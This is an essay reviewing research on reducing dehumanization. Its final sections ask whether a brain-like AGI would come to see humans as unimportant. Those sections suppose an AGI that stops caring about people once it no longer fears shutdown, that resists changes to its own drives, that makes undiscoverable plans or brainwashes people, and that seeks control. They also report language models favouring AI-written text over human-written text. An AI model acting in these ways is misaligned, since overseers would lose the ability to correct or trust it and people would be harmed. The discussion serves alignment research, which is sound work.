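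Contact between groups may reduce prejudice less than the published literature suggests. Field experiments usually find that contact reduces prejudice, but Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, finds signs across the evidence as a whole of p-hacking (choosing among analyses until one gives a statistically significant result) and of researchers leaving disappointing results unpublished. Lowe therefore reviews only experiments with plans registered in advance.

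Friendly contact may also have a drawback for the weaker group. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. On average, those who had more contact with the advantaged group supported social change slightly less. This may be because people who support change less are more willing to mix, but the result fits Jackman's view that affection from a stronger group discourages resistance.

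### Thinking about one person's tastes

Individuation can take seconds, whereas contact takes months to arrange and changes many things at once. Individuation is based on the idea that people often don't think about the minds of those they look down on, and that a small prompt might be enough to change that.

Harris and Fiske, in *Dehumanized Perception*, found some evidence for the first half of that idea. They showed 119 students photographs and asked each to describe a day in the life of one kind of person. Students who wrote about a homeless woman or a drug addict used fewer mental-state verbs than those who wrote about people such as a firefighter or an elderly man, although their descriptions were about as long. Yet the students did not reliably rate homeless people and addicts as less capable of complex emotions, so they seem to have overlooked these people's minds without denying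 that they had them.

In 2007, Harris and Fiske scanned participants' brains while they looked at photographs of people and judged either how old each person was or what food the person would like. Judging age puts someone in a category, whereas judging food preferences requires thinking about the person as an individual. The medial prefrontal cortex, which had responded weakly to homeless people and addicts in the 2006 study, was more active when participants judged food preferences than when they judged age.

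This result is easy to overstate. Harris and Fiske report that activity increased, not that it reached the level for other groups. They also found that judgments about despised groups activated a different part of the region from judgments about everyone else, so participants may have been thinking about the two differently. *Differences in Explicit Stereotype Activation among Social Groups* notes that other researchers had not replicated the weak response that the prompt was meant to correct.

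*How clinicians make (or avoid) moral judgments of patients* describes a related experiment in which White Americans who looked at Black faces showed automatic stereotyping and a response in the amygdala. Both disappeared when participants had to guess whether the person pictured liked a particular vegetable, but also when they only had to look for a dot on the photograph. Looking for a dot doesn't require thinking about the person's mind, so the vegetable question may have worked partly by distracting participants from race.

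Learning personal details about someone may also reduce dehumanization less when that person belongs to an out-group. In *The Neural Origins of Superficial and Individuated Judgments*, Freeman, Schiller and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of sixteen White volunteers as they judged the personalities of 24 men. For half the men, the volunteers read personal details, such as that the man had promised not to smoke in the apartment because his roommate was trying to quit. For the others, they read irrelevant facts, such as that Alaska is the largest state. The personal details increased activity in several brain areas linked to thinking about minds, but in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex they did so only when the man was White.

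With sixteen volunteers, that last finding needs repeating. If it holds, the same information has less effect when it concerns someone from another group.

### A small study of mimicry

Some of the proposed remedies have little evidence to support them, as one experiment shows. In *The Influence of Mimicry on the Reduction of Infra-Humanization*, Szuster and Wojnarowska (2016) showed 117 female students in Warsaw a five-minute film of a young woman talking about her career at a large company. They told some students to copy her facial expressions and others not to, and gave the rest no instructions. The students then rated how often she felt various emotions, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often).

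Those who copied her expressions rated her secondary emotions at 2.94 on average, compared with 2.71 among those who had to avoid copying her and 2.55 among those with no instructions. Ratings of her primary emotions did not differ reliably. A pattern this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is only just statistically significant.

The researchers had planned to use software to check which students were copying the woman's expressions, but poor lighting and head movements spoiled the recordings. Copying someone's expressions also requires watching her face closely, and that attention alone might have produced the result. The woman was hardly an outsider, since she differed from the students mainly in having a job. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted until the next day.

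Szuster and Wojnarowska cite an earlier experiment that measured behavior. People watched a film of a man from an animal charity and could give money on their way out. Those who had copied his expressions gave €1.06 on average, and those who had avoided copying him gave €0.30. The experiment measured generosity, so it doesn't show that anyone came to seem more human.

### Imagining a view and asking about it

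Perspective-taking, or trying to imagine a situation as someone else sees it, can improve attitudes toward people with a bad reputation. In one study from *Perspective-Taking Increases Willingness to Engage in Intergroup Contact*, 112 people in London wrote a short narrative, and some were told to take a homeless person's perspective as they wrote. A separate group of participants had said that others see homeless people as dirty, lazy and aggressive. Across the paper's studies, perspective-taking made people more willing to have contact with members of such groups. If they acted on that willingness, a few minutes of writing could lead to the kind of contact that has longer-lasting effects.

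But people can feel closer to someone and still be wrong about what that person thinks. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments on whether perspective-taking makes people more accurate. Participants tried, for example, to tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict which activities their spouse would enjoy. Perspective-taking made them rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Overall, it made them slightly less accurate, if anything, and sometimes more confident, although most people expected it to help.

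In the last experiment, participants who could discuss the questions with the other person beforehand became more accurate. This makes sense, because people can only imagine another person's life using what they already believe. Someone who believes that homeless people are lazy may imagine a homeless man's day in vivid detail and still picture him as lazy.

Becoming more confident without becoming more accurate is a risk for anyone who holds power over others. A manager who has imagined what her staff want may feel she no longer needs to ask them. However, these experiments tested how accurately people judged particular thoughts and feelings, not whether they saw others as human. Someone can care a great deal about what a person wants and still be wrong about it.

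### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

Another remedy aims to weaken metadehumanization among American partisans, who exaggerate how much the other party dehumanizes them. In *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions*, Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 4,154 people in total and told some of them about this mistake. The message explained the ape-to-human drawing and reported that members of each party rate their opponents as more human than those opponents think they do.

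The first experiment had a flaw. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the message but had no way to remove similar people from the comparison group, who had not read it. They fixed this in the second by giving the comparison group the message at the end and applying the same test, and the effect remained. The third experiment followed 2,127 Democrats and Republicans for about a week. These are the reductions compared with people who read nothing, in standard deviations:

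| Attitude toward the other party | Immediately | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Dislike | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Wish to keep a distance | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Anti-democratic spite | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Anti-democratic spite means being willing to bend democratic rules or harm the country to hurt the other party. The reduction in spite was small at first and no longer reliable after a week. The message also worked better on Democrats and did not reduce Republicans' spite.

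The effect on dehumanization is large for such a short message, but part of it may come from the method. Just before participants used the drawing themselves, they learned what it was for and that researchers regard a low rating as dehumanizing. Some may have raised their ratings because they now knew how a low one would look. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the correction from that of mentioning dehumanization, because the comparison group read nothing about dehumanization. The drawing also can't distinguish participants who saw the other party's members differently from those who had only stopped returning an insult.

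Attempts to apply the idea elsewhere have had mixed results. In work cited by Landry and colleagues, Pavetich and Stathi told people that another group saw them as fully human. In four of the five studies that measured dehumanization, this message reduced it no more than a neutral one did. Those participants had dehumanized the other group much less to begin with, so there was less to reduce.

*Ameliorating War's Shadows*, a newer experiment with about 200 people, suggests the approach could matter after a war. Participants led to believe the other side saw them as human scored 3.30 on average for dehumanizing that side, compared with 5.56 among those led to believe the opposite. The difference was smaller among people with more disturbing memories of the war. But the experiment had no neutral group, so some or all of the gap may exist because believing the opposite made people more hostile.

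Corrections seem to work best on the attitude they mention. In their second experiment, Landry and colleagues told another group of partisans that the other party disliked them less than they thought. This reduced dislike by 14.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.3 for the message about dehumanization. The message about dehumanization did more to reduce dehumanization.

A much larger study of American partisans fits this pattern. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 brief treatments on 32,059 people. Many reduced dislike of the other party, but fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. Correcting mistaken beliefs about the other side's views was among the most effective ways to reduce that support. Dislike fell most when treatments introduced sympathetic individuals from the other party or emphasized an identity that both parties shared. Dehumanization was not one of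 the study's main outcomes, so it can't confirm the largest effect that Landry and colleagues found, but it does suggest that efforts to protect elections should include correcting beliefs about them.

Correcting people's beliefs about how the other side sees them also works only if the truth is better than they fear. An accurate report of how Israelis and Palestinians rated each other during the 2014 Gaza war might confirm what each side already suspected, or make things worse.

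### Reasons to attend to a mind

Most of these remedies give someone a reason to attend to a particular mind. A student in a semester of online conversations has to work out what her partner means. Someone guessing whether a stranger likes broccoli has to think about that stranger, and someone who asks a question has to listen to the answer. Making a manager responsible for individual employees may work the same way. Correcting a belief about the other party fits less well, because people learn what millions of others think on average, but it still directs attention to what those others think.

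People can also come to see a group as more human without paying attention to its members. In one study in *Priming attachment security and outgroup humanization*, participants looked at pictures of parents cradling infants, couples in love, and children with their grandparents, which were meant to make them feel secure. They then attributed more humanity to homeless people, although the pictures had nothing to do with homelessness. A second study found a similar effect for the Roma. Capozza and colleagues also mention research in which people saw other groups as more human after researchers weakened their belief that humans are superior to animals. That approach changes how people think about resembling an animal, without telling them anything about the group.

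Nearly all of these studies measured ratings, reaction times or brain activity, so there is little evidence about how participants later treated people. There is also little evidence about which effects last. The effect of the message to partisans shrank by over 40% within about a week, while the students in the nine-week program were still less biased after a year. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different attitudes in different groups. But repeated conversations would plausibly have a longer effect than a single message, because each one gives people a new reason to think about the person they are talking to.

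## Whether a far more capable mind with human instincts would see humans as lesser

Most remedies for dehumanization rely on social instincts that people already have, such as feeling bad when someone nearby is in pain. An artificial mind would have such instincts only if its designers built them in or its training happened to produce them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has spent years trying to work out how designers could build them into brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation work roughly like a human brain's.

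In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns about the world over a lifetime. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine how it works. Its innate drives make it pleasant to eat when hungry and unpleasant to get hurt. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, the steering subsystem sets goals for the learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything.

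The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its innate drives as a reward function, the part of a program that scores what happens as good or bad. They could reward it only for making money. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes assumes that the first brain-like AGI would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lied and cheated whenever doing so helped. A high opinion of humans would not restrain such a mind, so its designers would need to give it some reason to care about humans.

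### How sympathy works

Byrnes looks for that reason in what he calls sympathy reward, the subject of *Social drives 1* (2025). It makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. He proposes that it works roughly like this:

1. Simple detectors in the brainstem react to faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a flag, a signal that one is thinking of another member of one's own species. The brain also learns to switch the flag on for people who are not in the room, much as someone can feel jumpy on hearing that there is a spider behind him.
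2. While the flag is on, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body. If a feeling such as stress comes to mind at that moment, the steering subsystem treats it as the other person's.
3. A friend-or-enemy setting determines how the observer reacts. A friend's pain feels bad, and an enemy's pain feels good.
4. The observer reacts more strongly if the other person seems important. Byrnes feels warmly toward both his neighbor and his boss, for example, but he reacts more to his boss's feelings because more is at stake.

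Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but multiplying some made-up numbers shows roughly how the parts combine. In each row of this table, the other person seems to be in pain, which counts as −10:

| Who is in pain | Flag | Friend or enemy | Importance | Observer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An important friend | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −8 |
| An important enemy | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| A friendly but unimportant stranger | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
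| Someone who seems like an automaton | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

An observer can therefore lose nearly all concern for someone without hating him.

This is still a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the detectors, but he calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the flag, but suggests researchers could look for them by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs.

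### Five ways sympathy can fail

Byrnes lists five ways in which someone can suffer without arousing an observer's sympathy. Each resembles a finding described earlier, and a large gap in speed or ability would affect them differently:

| Why sympathy fails | Related finding | Likely effect of a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| The observer isn't thinking about the person | Students used fewer mental-state verbs when they described a homeless woman's or a drug addict's day | Stronger, if the observer no longer needs people |
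| The observer doesn't see a person | Students saw less mind in a cartoon blob that moved faster or slower than the people around it | Possibly stronger, but the evidence is weak |
| The observer sees an enemy | People expected others to attack an immigrant group more if it seemed cold | Little effect by itself |
| The person seems unimportant | Listeners who felt powerful were less moved by a stranger's distress | Stronger |
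| The observer thinks the person is fine | Imagining another person's view did not make people better at judging it | Probably weaker |

A large gap in ability would most directly affect how important humans seemed. In Byrnes's account, importance depends on what is at stake for the observer. An AGI would have a lot at stake in dealing with humans while it needed them to run its power stations or feared that they would shut it down, but very little once it could do everything itself and nobody could stop it. If importance fell from 0.8 to 0.01 in the example above, a friend's pain would count as −0.1 instead of −8, and almost any other goal would outweigh it. Such a mind might treat people well for years and then gradually stop caring as it became more powerful, without ever coming to dislike them. Its designers might be able to prevent this by fixing the importance of humans at a high level,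 though a human brain doesn't seem to work that way.

It might also think about humans less often. A self-sufficient AGI could leave humans out of its plans altogether, no matter how much attention it had to spare.

Byrnes gives examples of not seeing someone as a person, such as looking at his deformities instead of his face or thinking of him as an automaton. If the slow-motion argument is right, an AGI much faster than humans might similarly fail to see them as people, though probably not if it had read human books.

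Greater ability wouldn't in itself make an AGI see humans as enemies, and might make it less likely to, because humans would pose less of a threat. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. If designers could do that, a brain-like AGI would be less likely than a person to hurt anyone out of spite. But he has worried that adult social emotions may depend on one another, so that removing envy, for instance, would damage the rest.

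A more capable mind should be better at noticing when someone is not fine. But it could still make the mistake Byrnes describes, of wanting others to have what it would like for itself. An AGI that enjoyed solving problems all day might assume humans would be happiest doing the same.

### A reason to look away

Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant for an observer, who can relieve that feeling by helping. Byrnes points out that observers can also look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is hardly a person, doesn't matter or is doing fine. This fits the finding that students saw less mind in a cow or sheep when they were about to eat its meat.

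Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His explanations include love, a general desire for company, the pleasure of seeing oneself as compassionate, and anxiety that makes it hard to think about anything else. An AGI with sympathy but none of these would have more reason to look away than most people do.

A very capable mind might not need to ignore an illness or a famine, because it could end the suffering without giving up much. It would be more tempted to ignore harm caused by its own plans, since it could help only by giving up something it wanted. It would probably also be better than we are at inventing excuses.

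It could also use methods people never asked for to stop their suffering. Byrnes warns that an AGI driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. Such a mind would care very much about how humans felt but not about what they wanted, which in Mogensen's terms is a morality of humanity without a morality of respect.

### Whether it would care what humans think

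Byrnes believes that approval reward, the pleasure of having others think well of us, usually stops people from forcing happiness on each other. He traces it to the same brain circuit as sympathy. When people make eye contact with us, they are usually thinking about us, so our brains learn to want them to feel good about *us*, and not just to feel good. Over time this develops into pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to follow social norms.

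But how much we care about someone's approval also depends on how important they seem to us. Byrnes notes that a compliment from someone we greatly admire can change our lives, while we may hardly notice the same words from an unimpressive stranger. If humans came to seem unimportant, an AGI might lose both its sympathy for them and its interest in their approval. It would then have no reason to return their contempt or to respect their wishes.

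In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether norms would survive such a difference in power. On the pessimistic side, he argues that people behave well partly because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, for example, he pictures someone finding out. A superintelligence could make plans that nobody would ever discover, so this fear would not restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it could even brainwash people into adoring it.

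Arguing the optimistic side, Byrnes replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, though they don't expect either to expose them. He hates the thought of lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet he will openly disagree with people who do mind if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is honest mainly because he takes pride in it. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for thirty years.

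Byrnes thinks some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. That seems right, though his examples don't show how likely it is. Lee Kuan Yew is one man, and he still depended on millions of others. Someone who takes pride in honesty learned that pride among people who could catch him lying, and we don't know how long it would last if nobody ever could.

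### Which beings would trigger the instincts

One of Byrnes's readers objected in an online discussion that even if designers gave an AGI human social instincts, those instincts might apply to other AGIs and not to us. People feel a great deal of empathy for other people, less for apes, less again for the mammals they farm, and almost none for microbes. If the instinct is to be nice to others in proportion to how similar they are, an AGI would be nice to other AGIs and might treat humans as we treat microbes.

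Byrnes doesn't think kindness depends on similarity. Dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell very different from dogs. He suspects people like elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move. The detectors in the brainstem are crude. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he explains that what looks like an innate human face detector probably just responds to three dark blobs in a triangle. An AGI's designers could use ordinary image-recognition software instead and choose what it responded to. Byrnes thinks it would be easy to make an AGI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting, so it should also be possible to make it respond to humans.

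Farm animals are a problem for this answer. Pigs and cows have faces, and children find them cute, but most adults eat them. Byrnes himself notes that people who run factory farms can deal with animals without any influence from their social instincts. A face may prompt sympathy, but it can't make it last when people have a reason to suppress it.

In his 2026 account, Byrnes now says that "generalization" is too simple a word for how people come to care about some creatures and not others. Some people think of bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees, and the change can also go the other way. People constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and they tend to choose whichever feels better. If an AGI did the same, its designers could influence whom it cared about at first, but not necessarily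 whom it cared about later.

They could also make it care about too many things. Byrnes gives the example of someone who tries to improve the welfare of teddy bears. An AGI with an oversensitive face detector might spend resources on dolls instead of people. He would therefore tune the AGI to care about people in particular, and rely on people's own concern for animals to protect animals.

An AGI's companions during training would also matter. If developers trained many AGIs together in a simulation, where they had similar power and benefited from cooperating, the AGIs might develop social instincts toward one another. Byrnes says he has no idea whether an AGI with those instincts would treat humans as part of its own group, as outsiders, or as things to which the instincts didn't apply, and he thinks nobody can know in advance.

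Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who has often debated these questions with Byrnes, is more optimistic. He expects developers to use technology descended from video games to train and test AGIs in simulations with realistic humans. He thinks it would be strange if such an AGI failed to recognize real humans as thinking beings, since people readily see minds in animals and even objects. He also doubts that innate face and voice detectors would matter much for an AGI.

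Cannell's argument gives a good reason to expect that an AGI would know humans have minds. But it could know this and still see us as outsiders or as unimportant.

The two also disagree about how much of human social life is innate. In his account of their debate, Byrnes guesses that human social instincts consist of about thirty separate reactions, and that Cannell would say about five. Cannell argues that children learn to seek status because they discover that their parents' beliefs affect what happens to them. If he is right, designers could not keep an AGI from seeking status just by leaving out that drive, because it might learn to seek status from anyone whose opinion was useful to it. But it would presumably stop caring about human opinion once that opinion stopped being useful, whereas an innate wish for respect might last longer.

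### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, so humans can't expect to remain its boss. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton calls a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects that most AIs with these instincts would not remove them even if they could, because they would not want people to die.

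That last argument is strong if the instinct works to begin with. A parent who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. But an AI whose care was slightly misdirected would have the same reason to resist changing it.

A baby has no power over its mother and can do nothing useful for her, yet its crying matters a great deal to her. If designers could reproduce maternal care in an AI, its concern for humans would not have to depend on what it needed from them.

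However, a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whom it meets. Children outgrow this dependence, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. The result could be a kinder version of the paternalism Jackman describes.

Parental love also fails in some families. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, an essay that describes parenthood as evolution's solution to a problem similar to AI alignment, acknowledges that many parents neglect or abuse their children. When a human parent fails, relatives or the state can sometimes step in, but nobody could do that for humanity if the parent were a superintelligence.

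Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of one he had made for years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants AI systems that can act only to achieve set goals, within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy, obedience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over. LeCun also pointed out that parental instincts lead humans and many other species to care for helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

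This supports Byrnes's view that instincts can extend beyond one's own kind, but it also shows that they do so unreliably, since many people who would rescue a lost lamb still eat lamb. An AI with maternal instincts toward other AIs might be fond of humans in a similarly unreliable way.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's model at the same conference and argued for human-centered AI instead, according to Eastgate Software's company blog. Hinton defended the idea again that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. In March 2026 he was still warning that big technology companies had no meaningful plan for what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

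The proposal so far sets a goal but gives no method for reaching it. Byrnes has worked on the underlying problem for years, and he writes that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all". He tentatively suggests starting with an AGI that hates feeling confused and takes pride in finding out the truth and sharing it, then asking it to help work out what to do next. Such a mind would be quite different from a mother. People might find it easier to trust than a loving one, but honesty alone would not make it care about them.

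### What today's language models show

Language models already make choices that affect people, and some of those choices seem to favor other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described.

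If companies used such models to screen job applications, people who wrote their own might lose out to people who had a model write theirs. This wouldn't require the model to have a low opinion of humans, since it may simply favor the kind of wording it was trained to produce. The experiment measures preferences in prose more than how much weight a model gives to human pain or wishes.

Asking a model how well humans think and feel would not settle the question either. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and people generally describe humans as having rich inner lives. Developers then train the models further on how to answer users. A warm description of human minds could come from either kind of training, and wouldn't show what a model would do if it had something to gain from harming people.

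Brain-like AGI would also differ from these models in how it came to care about anything. Byrnes expects it to have innate drives and to keep learning from experience, as people do. In his account, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps leading to reward, so a brain-like AGI could become more or less fond of humans after its designers had finished testing it. In his debate with Cannell, he predicts that researchers who take a broadly brain-like approach will be the ones to build AGI. If the first AGI instead descends from today's language models, evidence about current models will matter more and his account of sympathy may matter less.
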